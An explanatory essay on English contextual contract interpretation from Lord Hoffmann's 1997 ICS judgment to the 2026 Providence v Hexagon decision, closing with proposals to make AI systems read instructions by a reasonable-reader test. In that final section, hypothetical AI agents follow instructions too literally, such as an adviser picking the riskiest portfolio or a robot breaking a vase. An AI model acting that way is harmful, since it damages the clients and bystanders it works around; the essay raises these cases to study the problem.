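# Lord Hoffmann's contextual reading of contracts as a model for how AI systems read instructions

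## The 1997 decision and its five principles

Contract interpretation is the part of contract law that settles what a written agreement requires when the parties disagree. Its leading modern statement in England is the judgment Lord Hoffmann gave on 19 June 1997 in *Investors Compensation Scheme v. West Bromwich Building Society* (1997), a case in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. He held that a contract means what a reasonable person who knew the parties' circumstances would take it to mean, even where the words by themselves mean something else. This approach is called contextual interpretation. Its rival, literalism, gives a text the meaning that its words and grammar carry alone, even when the writer was evidently trying to say something else. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since proposed similar tests for machines that follow written instructions, though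 few of them name Lord Hoffmann.

Behind the approach lies a distinction between what words mean and what a person means by using them. Lord Hoffmann illustrated it with Mrs Malaprop, the character in Sheridan's comedy *The Rivals* who reaches for long words and gets the wrong ones. When she calls someone "as obstinate as an allegory on the banks of the Nile", no dictionary will turn the allegory into a reptile. Her listeners manage it at once. They know what sort of creature lies about on the banks of the Nile, they pick one whose name sounds like "allegory", and they understand her to mean an alligator. (That the Nile has crocodiles is a further mistake, and it does no harm either.)

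English judges were slow to read legal documents this way. Lord Hoffmann reviewed the older cases in *Mannai Investment Co Ltd v Eagle Star Life Assurance Co Ltd*, a lease dispute that the Lords decided four weeks earlier and the Estates Gazette reported. Under the rule in those cases, a judge could use background facts to correct a mistaken name or description only if it fitted no real person or thing. In a case from 1870, a man named Peel had appointed "Francis Courtnay Thorpe" of Hampton as his executor, the person who carries out a will. Peel's old friend was Francis Corbet Thorpe, and Francis Courtenay Thorpe was the friend's twelve-year-old son. The judge refused to consider the friendship or the boy's age because the name in the will fitted the boy, so the boy was the executor. In an 1802 case, a landlord in Limehouse gave a tenant notice to quit a pub called the Waterman's Arms. The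 tenant's pub was the Bricklayer's Arms, but the court upheld the notice because the parish had no Waterman's Arms.

For commercial contracts, Lord Wilberforce had loosened this preference for plain meaning in the 1970s. In *Prenn v Simmonds* (1971) he said that the time had long passed when judges isolated agreements from the "matrix of facts" around them. Judges had to ask in what circumstances the parties used the words, and for what purpose. In *Reardon Smith Line Ltd v. Hansen-Tangen* (1976), the House of Lords considered a contract to hire a tanker that was still to be built in Japan. The contract described the ship as hull no. 354, but the builders numbered it 004. In the opening that Rogers, Chuah and Dockray reprint, Lord Wilberforce explained that the oil crisis of 1974 had wrecked the tanker market by the time the ship was ready, and that the charterers hoped to use the description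 to escape the contract. They failed, and Lord Wilberforce said that "No contracts are made in a vacuum". A court should know the commercial purpose of the deal, he said, which requires knowing how it came about and the market in which the parties were operating.

### A misplaced bracket

The 1997 dispute began with "home income plans". Independent financial advisers, working with certain building societies (mutual mortgage lenders), sold these plans in the late 1980s, mostly to elderly, retired homeowners. The homeowners mortgaged their houses at a high interest rate and put most of the money into bonds linked to the stock market. When shares and house prices fell and interest rates rose, they lost heavily. They had claims against the advisers for negligence, and possibly claims against the building societies and the solicitors who had acted on the mortgages. Where an adviser could not pay,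 Investors Compensation Scheme Ltd, a body set up under the Financial Services Act 1986, compensated the homeowners and took over their claims in return.

It did so through a form in which each investor assigned, or legally transferred, the claims against the adviser and "each and every Third Party Claim", meaning claims against anybody else over the same affair. Section 3(b) made an exception for the West Bromwich Building Society, against which the investor kept "Any claim (whether sounding in rescission for undue influence or otherwise)" that sought an abatement, or reduction, of the mortgage debt. Rescission undoes a contract, and each side gives back what it received. Undue influence, an abuse of trust or pressure, is one of several grounds for it.

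Both the compensation body and groups of investors then sued West Bromwich for the same damages, so the court had to decide who owned the claim. The investors and West Bromwich argued that "or otherwise" covered every kind of claim that would reduce the mortgage debt. Damages set against the debt would reduce it, so the investors had kept their claims for damages. The compensation body answered that the exception covered only rescission, which undoes the mortgage. If an investor won rescission, the court might substitute a lower interest rate, which would reduce the debt. On its reading, the investor could keep that benefit, but the damages claim had passed to the compensation body.

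Mr Justice Evans-Lombe, the trial judge, thought the investors' reading was more natural but rejected it because it led to a "ridiculous" commercial result. The advisers had no money, so only the building society and the solicitors were worth suing, and the society was the obvious target because it had lent at high rates on safe security. A body that had just paid out compensation would expect to take over the claim against the society. Other terms in the form provided for the compensation body to sue and pass any surplus to the investor, but the judge found none requiring an investor who won damages to pay anything back.

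The bracket troubled him too, because if the investors kept every claim, there seemed to be no reason to single out rescission for undue influence. Lord Hoffmann compared the wording to a lease in which the tenant must not keep "any pets (whether neutered Persian cats or otherwise)". The judge concluded that the drafting was mistaken and read the words as "Any claim sounding in rescission (whether for undue influence or otherwise)". In effect he moved the opening bracket and the word "whether" three words to the right. He was uneasy about this change, which he said did violence to the natural meaning and looked more like rectification, a separate remedy in which a court rewrites a document that fails to record what the parties agreed.

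This did not help the compensation body at first, because the judge also held that nobody can assign some of the remedies for a single wrong and keep the others, so the whole transfer failed. The Court of Appeal disagreed with him about the meaning. Lord Justice Leggatt held that the judge's reading was "not an available meaning of the words", and saw nothing absurd in the investors keeping all their claims against the society.

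Four of the five judges in the House of Lords agreed with the trial judge on meaning, and Lord Hoffmann, who spoke for them, added reasons. The form came with a plain-language explanatory note, in which investors read that they were giving up "all those rights" against anyone else. Lord Hoffmann started by assuming that a layman who read only the note would get an accurate account. If the investors had kept their damages claims against West Bromwich, the note was badly misleading. But a layman would hardly think of a smaller debt after rescission as a claim at all, because the homeowner receives no money and merely owes less. A cautious lawyer might think of it as one and add a clause to deal with it.

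He also found it very odd to split the damages claims. The investor had suffered one loss, and nobody could recover it twice. On the investors' reading, the compensation body would own the claim against the solicitors while the investor owned a claim for the same money against West Bromwich, and the outcome might depend on who got judgment first. He also thought that no lawyer who just wanted to reserve all claims against West Bromwich would have written the bracketed words or limited the reservation to sums still owing on the mortgage.

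The trial judge's remaining objection was that the law does not allow such a division. Lord Hoffmann answered that section 3(b), on the narrow reading, did not divide anything. A right to damages is property that its owner can transfer, whereas only the owner of the house can sensibly hold the right to have its mortgage undone (rescission). The compensation body therefore acquired every claim for damages, and the investors could still ask for rescission. In the Chancery Division's *Investors Compensation Scheme Limited v West Bromwich Building Society* (1999), where Mr Justice Evans-Lombe tried the claims themselves, the compensation body sued as the investors' assignee.

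### The five principles

Before turning to the form, Lord Hoffmann explained that judges had come to read contracts by the common-sense principles people use to interpret "any serious utterance" in ordinary life, and had discarded almost all the "old intellectual baggage" of legal interpretation. His principles, in plain words, are these.

1. To interpret a document is to find the meaning it would convey to a reasonable person who had all the background knowledge reasonably available to the parties when they made the contract.
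2. The background is Lord Wilberforce's matrix of fact, and it is wide. It takes in "absolutely anything" that would have affected how a reasonable person understood the language, so long as the parties could reasonably have known it. (Later judgments put limits on this.)
3. Judges leave out the parties' earlier negotiations and their statements of what they privately intended. They admit that evidence only when someone asks for rectification.
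4. The meaning of a document differs from the meaning of its words. Dictionaries and grammars supply the second. The first is what the parties would reasonably have been understood to mean by using those words against that background. Background can settle an ambiguity, and occasionally it shows that the parties used the wrong words or syntax.
5. People do not often make linguistic mistakes, least of all in formal documents, and this is the sense in the old rule that words bear their "natural and ordinary meaning". But where the background shows that something must have gone wrong with the language, a judge need not credit the parties with an intention they plainly could not have had.

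The rule about natural and ordinary meaning is a canon of interpretation, a rule of thumb for reading legal texts. Lord Hoffmann turned it into a presumption about how people behave, which evidence can rebut. The idea that background can expose an error of syntax decided the appeal. Here, the advisers' lack of money, the note and the law of rescission exposed the error. In corrective interpretation, a judge reads a text as if its author had corrected an evident mistake, but leaves the document itself unchanged.

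A contract means what an imagined reasonable person who knew the background would have understood it to mean, rather than what the parties privately intended. *Construing Contracts with Mistakes in Them*, an article in Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly, notes the awkward consequence that a judge who suspects a mistake cannot ask the parties whether they made one. The court could not ask the draftsman of section 3(b) either. Lord Lloyd, the only dissenter, remarked that the preliminary drafts might well have explained why the section mentioned "undue influence".

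Lord Hoffmann attributed the exclusion of such material to "practical policy" and conceded that legal reading differs from ordinary life in this one respect. Lord Wilberforce had argued instead in *Prenn v Simmonds* that evidence of negotiations is "unhelpful" because positions shift with every letter and only the final document records a consensus. Even if one side knew the other's aim, it may have agreed to only part of it. If Lord Wilberforce was right, a reasonable reader would lose little by ignoring the drafts. But Lord Hoffmann's concession implies that such a reader would sometimes want them, and that courts exclude them for other reasons.

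### The wrong date and the wrong paper

To support reading past wrong words, Lord Hoffmann cited *Mannai Investment Company Ltd v Eagle Star Life Assurance Company Ltd* (1997), a lease dispute decided four weeks earlier, on 21 May. The House of Lords had split three to two over a date that was wrong by one day. A tenant held offices in Jermyn Street, London, on ten-year leases running from 13 January 1992, and could end them early by giving at least six months' notice "to expire on the third anniversary" of the start. Rents fell and the tenant decided to leave, but its notices named 12 January 1995, one day before the anniversary.

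The Court of Appeal held the notices invalid because "12 January" cannot mean "13 January". It followed the 1942 decision in *Hankey v Clavering*, in which a landlord had written 21 December instead of 25 December. Lord Greene accepted that the date was obviously a slip, but ruled that the notice failed however certain the recipient might be of what the landlord meant.

In the Estates Gazette report, Lord Hoffmann works through what a sensible landlord would make of the tenant's letter. The landlord has the lease and sees that the notice refers to the break clause by number. It is too improbable that the tenant wants to leave on the 12th or not at all, so the landlord concludes that it wants to leave on the 13th, the day the lease allows. Hoffmann also imagines someone who has gone to great trouble to get two tickets for a Beethoven concert at the Royal Festival Hall on 13 January, and who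 tells the friend with the other ticket, "I'll see you at the Festival Hall concert on January 12". The friend will come on the 13th. Under the old rule, a court would agree with the friend's reading only if the hall had no concert on the 12th. If another orchestra were playing Stockhausen that evening, the court would take the speaker to have meant that concert.

The majority overruled the old cases and adopted a test from 1976: "Is the notice quite clear to a reasonable tenant reading it?" The test also requires that the notice could not mislead the tenant. The judge who framed it was interpreting a notice, served in 1974, that purported to end a lease in 1973. He read the date as 1975, the only year that made sense. He added that if the typist had put 1976, the error would probably have been incurable, since the landlord might really have meant 1976. A notice containing a mistake is therefore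 valid only if both the mistake and the intended meaning are plain to the reader.

The obvious objection was that a tenant who uses a break clause must comply with it strictly. Lord Hoffmann agreed, and said that if the lease had required notice on blue paper, a notice on pink paper would have been useless, however clear the tenant's wish to leave. But this clause required only that the notice convey a certain meaning, and it did. Niranjan (2014) distinguishes a clause that calls for a message from one that sets a condition independent of what words mean, and uses the distinction to defend a later Court of Appeal decision that a tenant's mistake was fatal. Knowing the background can help a reader understand a garbled message, but it cannot satisfy a condition such as the colour of the paper.

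The two dissenters understood what the tenant was trying to do. Lord Goff said the parties had agreed which notice would end the lease, and the tenant had served a different one: "The key does not fit the lock". Lord Jauncey asked which errors would not be excused, since anyone who serves a notice under a contract intends it to comply. Lord Hoffmann accepted that some documents must be taken at face value. Those that banks handle under commercial letters of credit are an example, because readers with different knowledge might otherwise give the same document different meanings. This problem does not arise with a lease, since landlord and tenant both have a copy.

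### Lord Lloyd's dissent

In the House of Lords a month later, Lord Lloyd also asked how a reasonable reader would understand the document, instead of defending the old rules. He considered how it would read to an ordinary investor, the person to whom the compensation body had addressed it. In his account, the investor starts with the explanatory note, which deals mainly with the failed adviser. The line about giving up rights against "anyone else" gives company directors as its example, and probably does not make him think of the building society. At section 3(b), he sees that he keeps any claims against West Bromwich for an abatement. He hardly pauses over the bracket, taking it to mean "whether or not" the claim is one for rescission. The word "abatement" looks odd to him, so he asks a lawyer, who tells him that here it means reduction. He signs, believing that he can still sue the society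 to reduce his debt, and thinks the arrangement is fair.

Lord Lloyd called the drafting "slovenly" but thought the meaning tolerably clear. He admitted that the words in brackets added nothing to the meaning, but this is often true of brackets that open with "whether" and close with "or otherwise", which are there to stress that the general words are wide. The judge had moved words meant to widen "any claim" to a place where they narrowed it. This narrow reading also made words redundant, because it left section 3(b) as an elaborate way of preserving only an adjustment to charges and interest.

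He did not find the commercial result ridiculous either. Most investors had received between half and three-quarters of their losses, so they had good reason to go on suing, and over 500 had done so. The compensation body existed to compensate investors and could pursue 197 solvent firms of solicitors. He conceded some anomalies. An investor who used the compensation to pay off the mortgage would have no debt left to reduce and would lose the claim, while one who spent the money on a holiday would keep it. But he thought these anomalies were not nearly enough to show that the parties cannot have meant what they wrote. He accepted that purposive interpretation, which reads a text in the light of its aim, was useful where a court could identify the aim with reasonable certainty. "But creative interpretation is another thing altogether", he said, and courts must not let the first shade into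 the second.

Lord Hoffmann disagreed, saying that the form was for lawyers and the note for laymen, so the bracket had to make sense to someone who knew the law of rescission. He answered the charge of doing violence to language by saying that politicians, celebrities and Mrs Malaprop mangle their words and still get their meaning across. If anyone does violence to natural meanings, he said, it is they and not their listeners. Lord Justice Leggatt had quoted Humpty Dumpty, who tells Alice in *Through the Looking-Glass* that by "glory" he means "a nice knock-down argument". Lord Hoffmann replied that, as Humpty Dumpty admitted, Alice could not have known this until he told her, but that she would have understood him once he had, or if she could have worked it out from the background. A speaker's meaning therefore counts if a reasonable listener would infer it, even if no dictionary supports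 it, but not if no listener could.

This answers the claim that a court can never find a mistake of syntax by interpretation, but it gives less support to the claim that section 3(b) contained one. Lord Hoffmann did not address the point that most investors were still out of pocket. He more or less agreed with Lord Lloyd that the narrow reading made the clause unnecessary, and thought the draftsman had confused which claims the investor was transferring with which benefits the investor had to hand over. In *Mannai* even the dissenters could see the slip, whereas Lord Lloyd and the Court of Appeal thought section 3(b) was clumsily drafted but contained no mistake for a court to correct.

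## How English courts extended and then restrained the approach

The 1997 speech alarmed some distinguished commercial lawyers, who expected it to overload courts and arbitrators with background material. In *BCCI v Ali* (2001), Lord Hoffmann clarified that by "absolutely anything" he had meant anything a reasonable person would regard as relevant. A harder question was how sure a court must be of a mistake before it departs from the words, since judges had disagreed about whether the same bracketed phrase contained one. The Lords returned to this question in 2009, in a case about a payment formula whose two readings differed by £3.6 million.

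### A formula with two answers

In *Chartbrook Ltd v Persimmon Homes Ltd & Ors* (2009), the house-builder Persimmon had agreed to get planning permission for Chartbrook's site in Wandsworth, London, build flats and shops there and sell them. Persimmon would keep the proceeds and pay Chartbrook for the land. One part of the price came from fixed rates, such as £76.34 per square foot of flats, and both sides put it at £4,683,565. The contract defined the other part, the "Additional Residential Payment", as "23.4% of the price achieved for each Residential Unit in excess of" a guaranteed minimum, "less the Costs and Incentives".

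The guaranteed minimum was the residential land value divided by the number of flats, or £53,438 for a flat of 700 square feet. Costs and incentives were what Persimmon spent on winning over buyers, for example by paying their legal fees. If P is the sale price of a flat, M the minimum and C the costs and incentives, the two sides read the definition like this:

- Chartbrook: 23.4% × (P − M − C)
- Persimmon: 23.4% × (P − C) − M, or nothing if that is below zero

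The parties had expected a 700-square-foot flat to sell for about £200,000. At that price, with no incentives, Chartbrook's formula gives an extra payment of £34,296 and Persimmon's gives nothing, because 23.4% of £200,000 is only £46,800. At £250,000, Chartbrook's formula gives £45,996 and Persimmon's gives £5,062. Over the whole development, Chartbrook claimed £4,484,862 and Persimmon offered £897,051.

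The trial judge and two of the three judges in the Court of Appeal sided with Chartbrook, whose reading followed ordinary grammar. Lord Hoffmann agreed about the grammar but thought the result made no commercial sense. On Chartbrook's reading, the "additional" payment fell due whenever a flat sold for more than £53,438, which in practice meant always. Chartbrook replied that the housing market might collapse, but Lord Hoffmann saw no reason why anyone guessing at a crash would choose £53,438 instead of £50,000 or £60,000. Somebody had carefully worked out that figure as the value of the land under one flat, so it made sense to compare it only with Chartbrook's share of the sale price, not with the price of the whole flat.

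All five Lords found for Persimmon. For the test, Lord Hoffmann adapted two conditions that Mr Justice Brightman had set out in 1981. It must be clear both that something has gone wrong with the language and what a reasonable person would have understood the parties to mean. A judge may use the background in deciding whether each condition is met. Once both are met, Lord Hoffmann said, there is no limit to the amount of "red ink" a court may use.

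The second condition keeps a judge from correcting confused drafting by guesswork. Neither condition sets a threshold for clarity, and Lord Hoffmann admitted that a reading one person finds tolerable will strike another as absurd. In *No Rainy Sky over the Gower Peninsula*, the law firm Penningtons points out that three judges had thought Chartbrook's reading perfectly commercial before the Lords called its effects "arbitrary and irrational".

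### Why the negotiations stay out

Persimmon also wanted to use letters from before the contract to show that Chartbrook had accepted its offers. Its counsel, whose argument appears in the official law report, *Chartbrook Ltd and another v Persimmon Homes Ltd and another* (2009), distinguished evidence that one side had wanted a term from evidence that both had agreed on it, and asked the Lords to admit only the second. Counsel for Chartbrook answered that a formal contract is the definitive record, and that lawyers could not advise clients quickly if either party could rely on earlier negotiations to dispute its meaning.

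Lord Hoffmann agreed with Persimmon that evidence of negotiations could be relevant in principle, but he kept the rule excluding it. Lord Wilberforce had called such evidence unhelpful, and it usually is. But Lord Hoffmann accepted that negotiations sometimes contain a real consensus that a reasonable observer would use, so he had to justify the rule on practical grounds. Surrounding circumstances are facts that people seldom dispute, whereas statements made while bargaining are "drenched in subjectivity" and, if oral, open to dispute. One side or the other would always want the negotiations admitted as evidence. Since late 1992 the courts had allowed lawyers to cite ministers' statements in Parliament on the meaning of statutes, which led to a great deal of expensive searching and to ministers making statements in the hope of influencing judges. Negotiators might similarly learn to write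 letters designed to help their side in court.

He conceded that the rule may sometimes hold people to terms that a reasonable observer who had read everything would not have taken them to intend, but he thought economy and predictability could justify that.

Critics of the rule reply that it saves little, because the losing side usually claims rectification as well and the judge reads the letters anyway. Persimmon did claim rectification, and the House of Lords held that it would have been entitled to it if it had failed on interpretation. Baroness Hale added that she would not have found the interpretation so easy if she had not known what the parties agreed in their negotiations, which the court had formally set aside as evidence.

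### Documents that strangers read

The trial judge in *Chartbrook* thought the best reason for the bar on evidence of negotiations was fairness to outsiders. Someone who buys a contract or lends money on the strength of it was not there for the negotiations and may take the words at face value. Lord Hoffmann noted that this objection applies to all background evidence. Courts sometimes meet it by changing whom they imagine reading the document. Anyone can consult a company's articles of association (its internal constitution) on the companies register, so a judge interpreting them leaves out facts that only the founders knew. An ordinary contract is addressed to its parties, so a later buyer must ask about the background or accept the risk of not knowing it.

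The Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords in October 2009, took up the point that same month in *Re Sigma Finance*. Sigma was an investment company that had borrowed from many creditors over many years and then collapsed. Its security deed contained a sentence about paying debts that fell due in the first 60 days. Read alone, the sentence let a few creditors take nearly everything. Lord Collins said that the 1997 principles were of little help with such a deed, since it would be wrong to rely on circumstances that some of the creditors had never known. The majority still rejected the literal result, which shows that a court can avoid literalism without most of the background. They read the deed as a whole and inferred its commercial purpose from its own terms.

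In *Cherry Tree v Landmain* (2012), a private loan agreement had widened a lender's power to sell the mortgaged property, but the mortgage deed at the Land Registry did not mention the change. Although there was little doubt about what the borrower and lender had meant, two of the three judges in the Court of Appeal declined to read the change into the deed. Anyone can inspect a registered deed, and a reasonable reader would know that strangers rely on it without seeing the related documents. Lady Justice Arden dissented and would have corrected the deed by interpretation.

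### Common sense and the chalets

The commercial approach reached its high point in *Rainy Sky v Kookmin Bank* (2011). Several buyers had paid a Korean shipyard in instalments, and the bank had guaranteed refunds by promising to pay "all such sums" due under the shipbuilding contracts. The word "such" could refer to any refund of instalments, or only to the refunds listed in the previous paragraph. That list did not cover the yard's insolvency, the event for which a buyer would most want a guarantee. Lord Clarke, for a unanimous Supreme Court, held that if words have two possible meanings, a court may prefer the one that fits business common sense, but if they have only one, the court must apply it. He also endorsed a remark in *Oxwich Park*, quoted by Duncan (2015), that commercially minded judges would rank a contract's purpose above "niceties of language".

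Lord Neuberger warned in a case quoted by Penningtons that judges "are not always the most commercially minded" of people and should not be too confident about what is commercially reasonable. In 2015 he gave the leading judgment in a later case that tested how far he would apply that warning.

Oxwich Leisure Park in Wales has 91 holiday chalets on 99-year leases. According to the court's summary, *Arnold (Respondent) v Britton and others (Appellants) [2015] UKSC 36* (2015), each tenant had to pay "a proportionate part" of the landlord's expenses on roads, drains and lawns, "the yearly sum of Ninety Pounds", rising by ten per cent every three years in most leases and every year in 25 of them. The increases compound, so with yearly increases the charge after *n* years is £90 × 1.1ⁿ. For a lease granted in 1980, that is about £2,529 in 2015 and about £578,600 in 2072. With an increase every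 three years, the charge would be about £257 in 2015 and £1,570 in 2072.

The tenants argued that the £90 and its increases only set a ceiling, and that they owed a fair share of the real costs up to that amount. The court rejected this by four to one. Lord Neuberger thought the clause was clear, with the first half giving the purpose of the payment and the second half fixing the amount. Inflation had run above 10% for several years in the 1970s and 1980s, so both sides could be seen as gambling on it. A disastrous outcome is no evidence that the parties meant something else, because a judge must look at the bargain as it appeared on the day they made it. He also thought the tenants' reading did not cure the absurdity, since the parties were also unlikely to have agreed a ceiling so high that it would be meaningless (quoted in McCormick, *Arnold v Britton & Ors*, 2015).

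In *Chartbrook*, a judge could see both the error and how to correct it, but Lord Neuberger found only small slips in the chalet leases and no obvious correction. His reasoning is weakest on four leases that tenants had agreed to change, between 1998 and 2002, from three-yearly to yearly rises. Inflation was then about 3%, so a bet on rising prices cannot explain those changes. He called them extraordinary but enforced them. Lord Carnwath, dissenting, saw a conflict between a "proportionate" share and a fixed sum. He thought the landlord's reading so improbable that only the clearest words could justify it.

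### Did the law change?

Many lawyers read *Arnold* as a retreat. Duncan's subtitle was "stepping back from the brink". *Has the Rainy Sky Dried Up?* (2016) describes a "quiet war" in which professional contract drafters hold that a finished document should be read as written, even if one party failed to think of something.

The Supreme Court denied that there had been any retreat. Capita, an outsourcing company, had bought a firm that sold classic car insurance, and the firm's employees soon raised concerns about how it had treated customers. The sellers had promised to cover mis-selling losses that arose from claims or complaints. The firm had reported itself to the regulator and no customer had complained, so the court held that the promise did not apply. Separate warranties in the contract might have covered the loss, but Capita had missed the two-year limit for claiming under them.

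In *Wood v. Capita Insurance Service Limited [2017] UKSC 24* (2017), Lord Hodge described textualism and contextualism as tools that a judge should use together, rather than rival methods. A judge may start with the words or the background, so long as they check each suggested meaning against the rest of the contract and its commercial consequences. The weight each tool deserves depends on the document. Close reading may be enough for a complex agreement negotiated by skilled lawyers, while a short, informal one needs more background. Background also helps when professionals draft unclear clauses because they are working to deadlines or the two sides could not agree on clearer wording. Lord Hodge said of the earlier cases that "*Rainy Sky* and *Arnold* were saying the same thing".

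Legal scholars, including Rohan Havelock and David McLauchlan, have disputed whether the law changed at all. The judgments support the view that the stated test stayed the same. Lord Bingham showed in 2008 that most of the 1997 principles had older roots, and Lord Hoffmann himself wrote in *Chartbrook* that a one-sided bargain is not enough to show a mistake. The judgments differ in emphasis, however, and a judge who has just read that courts may use unlimited red ink to correct a contract will approach a strange clause differently from one who has just read that commercial sense must not undervalue the words.

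Lord Sumption, who had sat on both *Arnold* and *Wood*, thought the courts had retreated from Lord Hoffmann's approach and was glad of it. He began "A Question of Taste", a lecture he gave soon after *Wood*, by remarking that judges like to speculate about why businessmen draft contracts as they do. Newington-Bridges (2017), in *Wood v Capita Insurance Services [2017] UKSC 24* quotes him as calling this "a luxurious occupation". He argued that judges had used background and common sense to replace the language the parties chose with their own idea of fairness. He reasoned that commercial parties look after their own interests, and that their words are the best evidence of what they agreed.

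Lord Hoffmann replied in "Language and Lawyers" (2018) that people always rely on background to understand one another, so a judge who does so is finding the parties' meaning and has no need to improve on it. In *Chartbrook* he had already called it a fallacy that words have meanings independent of the people who use them. This is a good answer to the theory behind Lord Sumption's attack, but not to his practical worry that a judge can sincerely look for the parties' meaning and find his own sense of a reasonable deal instead. For example, the judges in *Chartbrook* all applied the same test but reached figures £3.6 million apart.

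### The test in 2026

Context can still produce a reading that neither party proposed. In *Sara & Hossein Holdings v Blacks Outdoor Retail* (2023), a lease made the landlord's certificate of the service charge "conclusive". The landlord said this ruled out any dispute, while the tenant said it covered only the landlord's costs and not whether the tenant was liable for them. The majority held that the tenant must pay at once but could dispute the bill afterwards. Lord Briggs dissented, saying he could not find that arrangement in the lease's wording. *Contracts in Practice* (Smith and Cheung, 2026) includes the case among the current authorities.

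In January 2026 the Supreme Court restated the law in *Providence Building Services Limited (Respondent) v Hexagon Housing Association Limited (Appellant)* (2026). Lord Burrows, with whom the other four judges agreed, called Lord Hoffmann's 1997 speech "seminal" and took from it the test of what the contract would mean to a reasonable person with the parties' background knowledge. He took from *Arnold* the primary importance of the words and the warning against rescuing anyone from a bad bargain, and from *Wood* the practice of repeatedly checking each reading against the contract and its consequences. Courts still disregard the parties' private intentions and earlier negotiations.

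The dispute concerned a widely used standard building contract. If the employer paid late, the contractor could give notice, then terminate if the money had still not arrived after 28 days. If the contractor "for any reason" did not terminate and the employer defaulted again, a further clause let the contractor terminate immediately. Hexagon, the employer, paid one bill two weeks late in December 2022 and missed the deadline for another the following May. Providence, the contractor, terminated the next day. The Court of Appeal thought this valid, since a contractor might not have terminated earlier because it never had the right to.

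Lord Burrows disagreed. If any second late payment were enough, the opening words of the further clause would serve no purpose. The matching clause for defaults by the contractor expressly covered a default that had been put right in time, and this clause did not. He then noted that, on that reading, two payments, each a day late, could end a contract worth millions, "a sledgehammer to crack a nut". He declined to consider whether contractors have enough protection against late payers. If they need more, he said, the industry body that publishes the form can redraft it.

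Hexagon's counsel had argued that a court interpreting a standard form should look for the intention of its drafters. Lord Burrows kept to the intention of the parties, judged objectively, but he reasoned that people who choose an industry form generally intend it to mean what it means for everyone else. The relevant background is therefore mostly what the whole trade knows. Even earlier editions of the form usually don't help, because the parties may have adopted the current one without comparing it with the last.

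Those who want to stay close to the words worry mainly about expense and unpredictability. A lawyer must collect, read and argue over every extra source of background before telling a client what a contract means, and an outsider may never see that material. Opponents of this view point to the results when a court will not consider background or will not act on it, such as a house-builder owing £3.6 million more than it had offered, or a chalet owner whose share of maintenance costs passes half a million pounds a year. Lord Hoffmann favoured predictability when he kept the bar on using negotiations to interpret a contract, but he said that the Lords did not have the material to strike the balance and suggested that a body such as the Law Commission might study it.

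## Proposals to have AI read instructions by a similar test

English judges apply Lord Hoffmann's principles to documents already in dispute. Henderson and Bench-Capon (2017), a solicitor and a computer scientist, set out to turn these principles into a procedure for a computer in *Interpreting Contracts Using English Common Law Rules as stated by Lord Hoffmann*. Later writers moved from contracts to the instructions people give AI systems, and drew mostly on American legal sources.

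### Lord Hoffmann's rules as a procedure

Henderson and Bench-Capon thought contracts were better suited to computers than statutes were. A contract has one meaning, fixed when the parties sign, whereas a statute's meaning may change as courts apply it to new cases. Lord Hoffmann's rules also exclude what each party privately intended, which would be very hard to represent in a program.

The procedure has four steps and relies on an ontology, a structured dictionary that lists each legal term's attributes and the values they can take. The entry for "claim" includes the claimant, the respondent, the cause of action, the remedy (damages or rescission) and whether the claim is settled. A lawyer can narrow a term to fit a dispute by restricting its values, just as "bird" narrows "animal" to creatures with feathers and two legs. The ontology stands in for what a reasonable reader knows about law.

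1. Select the terms needed to express the disputed phrase, a suggested reading of it and the background, and narrow them where necessary.
2. Identify from the background what a reasonable observer would take the parties to have intended.
3. Fill in the terms with the facts of the case, each in a form such as "claim 1, remedy, damages".
4. Check whether the suggested reading and the facts together logically imply the intention. If they do not, reject the reading.

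One of their three examples comes from *BCCI v Ali*. A bank's redundant employee had accepted a payment in settlement of "all or any claims", and later wanted damages for stigma, the harm that the job had done to his reputation. Nobody had thought of such a claim when the parties signed. In the simplified version, Alice and Bob agree to settle all claims between them, and the intention in step 2 is that if Alice has any claim against Bob, the agreement settles it. The program compares two readings:

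- The agreement settles every claim between Alice and Bob.
- The agreement settles a claim between them if its cause is breach of contract.

Only the wider reading implies the intention, because the narrower one leaves a stigma claim open. The program therefore accepts the wider reading and Alice loses her stigma claim. Lord Hoffmann had reached the same result, partly because the bank had paid more than the known claims were worth.

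Henderson and Bench-Capon measure their program against Lord Hoffmann's opinion, but in this case he dissented alone. The other four judges held that the settlement did not cover stigma claims. The program could have given the majority's answer just as easily, because a person has to supply the intention in step 2. In the example, that intention is "Alice and Bob intend to settle all their claims", which practically states the conclusion. If the intention had been to settle only the claims they knew about, the same logic would have favoured Alice. The procedure can test a reading against an intention, but in the hard English cases the judges disagreed about what the parties had intended.

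The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published advice in 2021 on smart legal contracts, in which a program carries out some of the terms. For terms written in code, it recommended asking what a reasonable person who understands code would take them to mean. This is the ordinary English test with a reader who can program. The reader needs to be a person because a programmer may see what the author of a mistaken line was trying to do, while a computer runs the line exactly as written.

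### From contracts to instructions

Nobody who writes a contract or gives an instruction can list everything that might happen. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, compared contracts with instructions to AI in 2018, starting from the economics of incomplete contracts. Suppose someone tells a robot to carry a box across an office as fast as it can, and a valuable vase is in the way. The instruction does not mention vases. But people do not make agreements as if they had "always lived alone on a desert island", a phrase Boeglin (2026) quotes in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*. Law and custom already settle whether it is wrong to break the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted researchers to build AI that could use law and custom to fill the gaps in its instructions.

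John Nay, then at Stanford, proposed putting legal standards into the instruction itself in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023). He imagined a client who tells an AI adviser to maximise her expected wealth at retirement. The adviser picks the riskiest portfolio because it has the highest expected value. The designers then tell it to maximise the chance of a comfortable minimum, and the next client ends up with assets that look valuable but that she cannot sell without sharply lowering their price. Because each new wording fixes one problem and leaves another, Nay suggested telling the adviser to act as a fiduciary, a person whom the law obliges to put a client's interests first. American courts have applied that duty to so many situations that the word "fiduciary" conveys more than any list of instructions could.

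Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, comes closer to Lord Hoffmann's imagined reader without naming him. Rane argues that AI researchers should train and test models against the reasonable person of American law. In a 1907 case Rane discusses, an employee threatened to quit unless his contract was renewed, and the company's president answered, "go ahead, you're all right". The president later said he had meant to postpone the question. The court held him to a renewal because a reasonable listener would have taken his answer as a yes. In another case, a teenager claimed a Harrier jet that a Pepsi commercial had jokingly offered for reward points, and lost because no reasonable viewer would have taken the offer seriously.

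Rane uses the reasonable person both to fix what words mean, as the English contract cases do, and to set a standard of careful conduct, as the law of negligence does. These are separate tests, since a system could understand an instruction perfectly and still carry it out carelessly. Rane also warns that what counts as reasonable varies from place to place. An American laboratory might build a system to spot poachers in drone footage of an African national park, and the system might flag a farmer shooting a predator to protect his livestock. A developer who adopts the standard has to decide whose idea of reasonableness to use.

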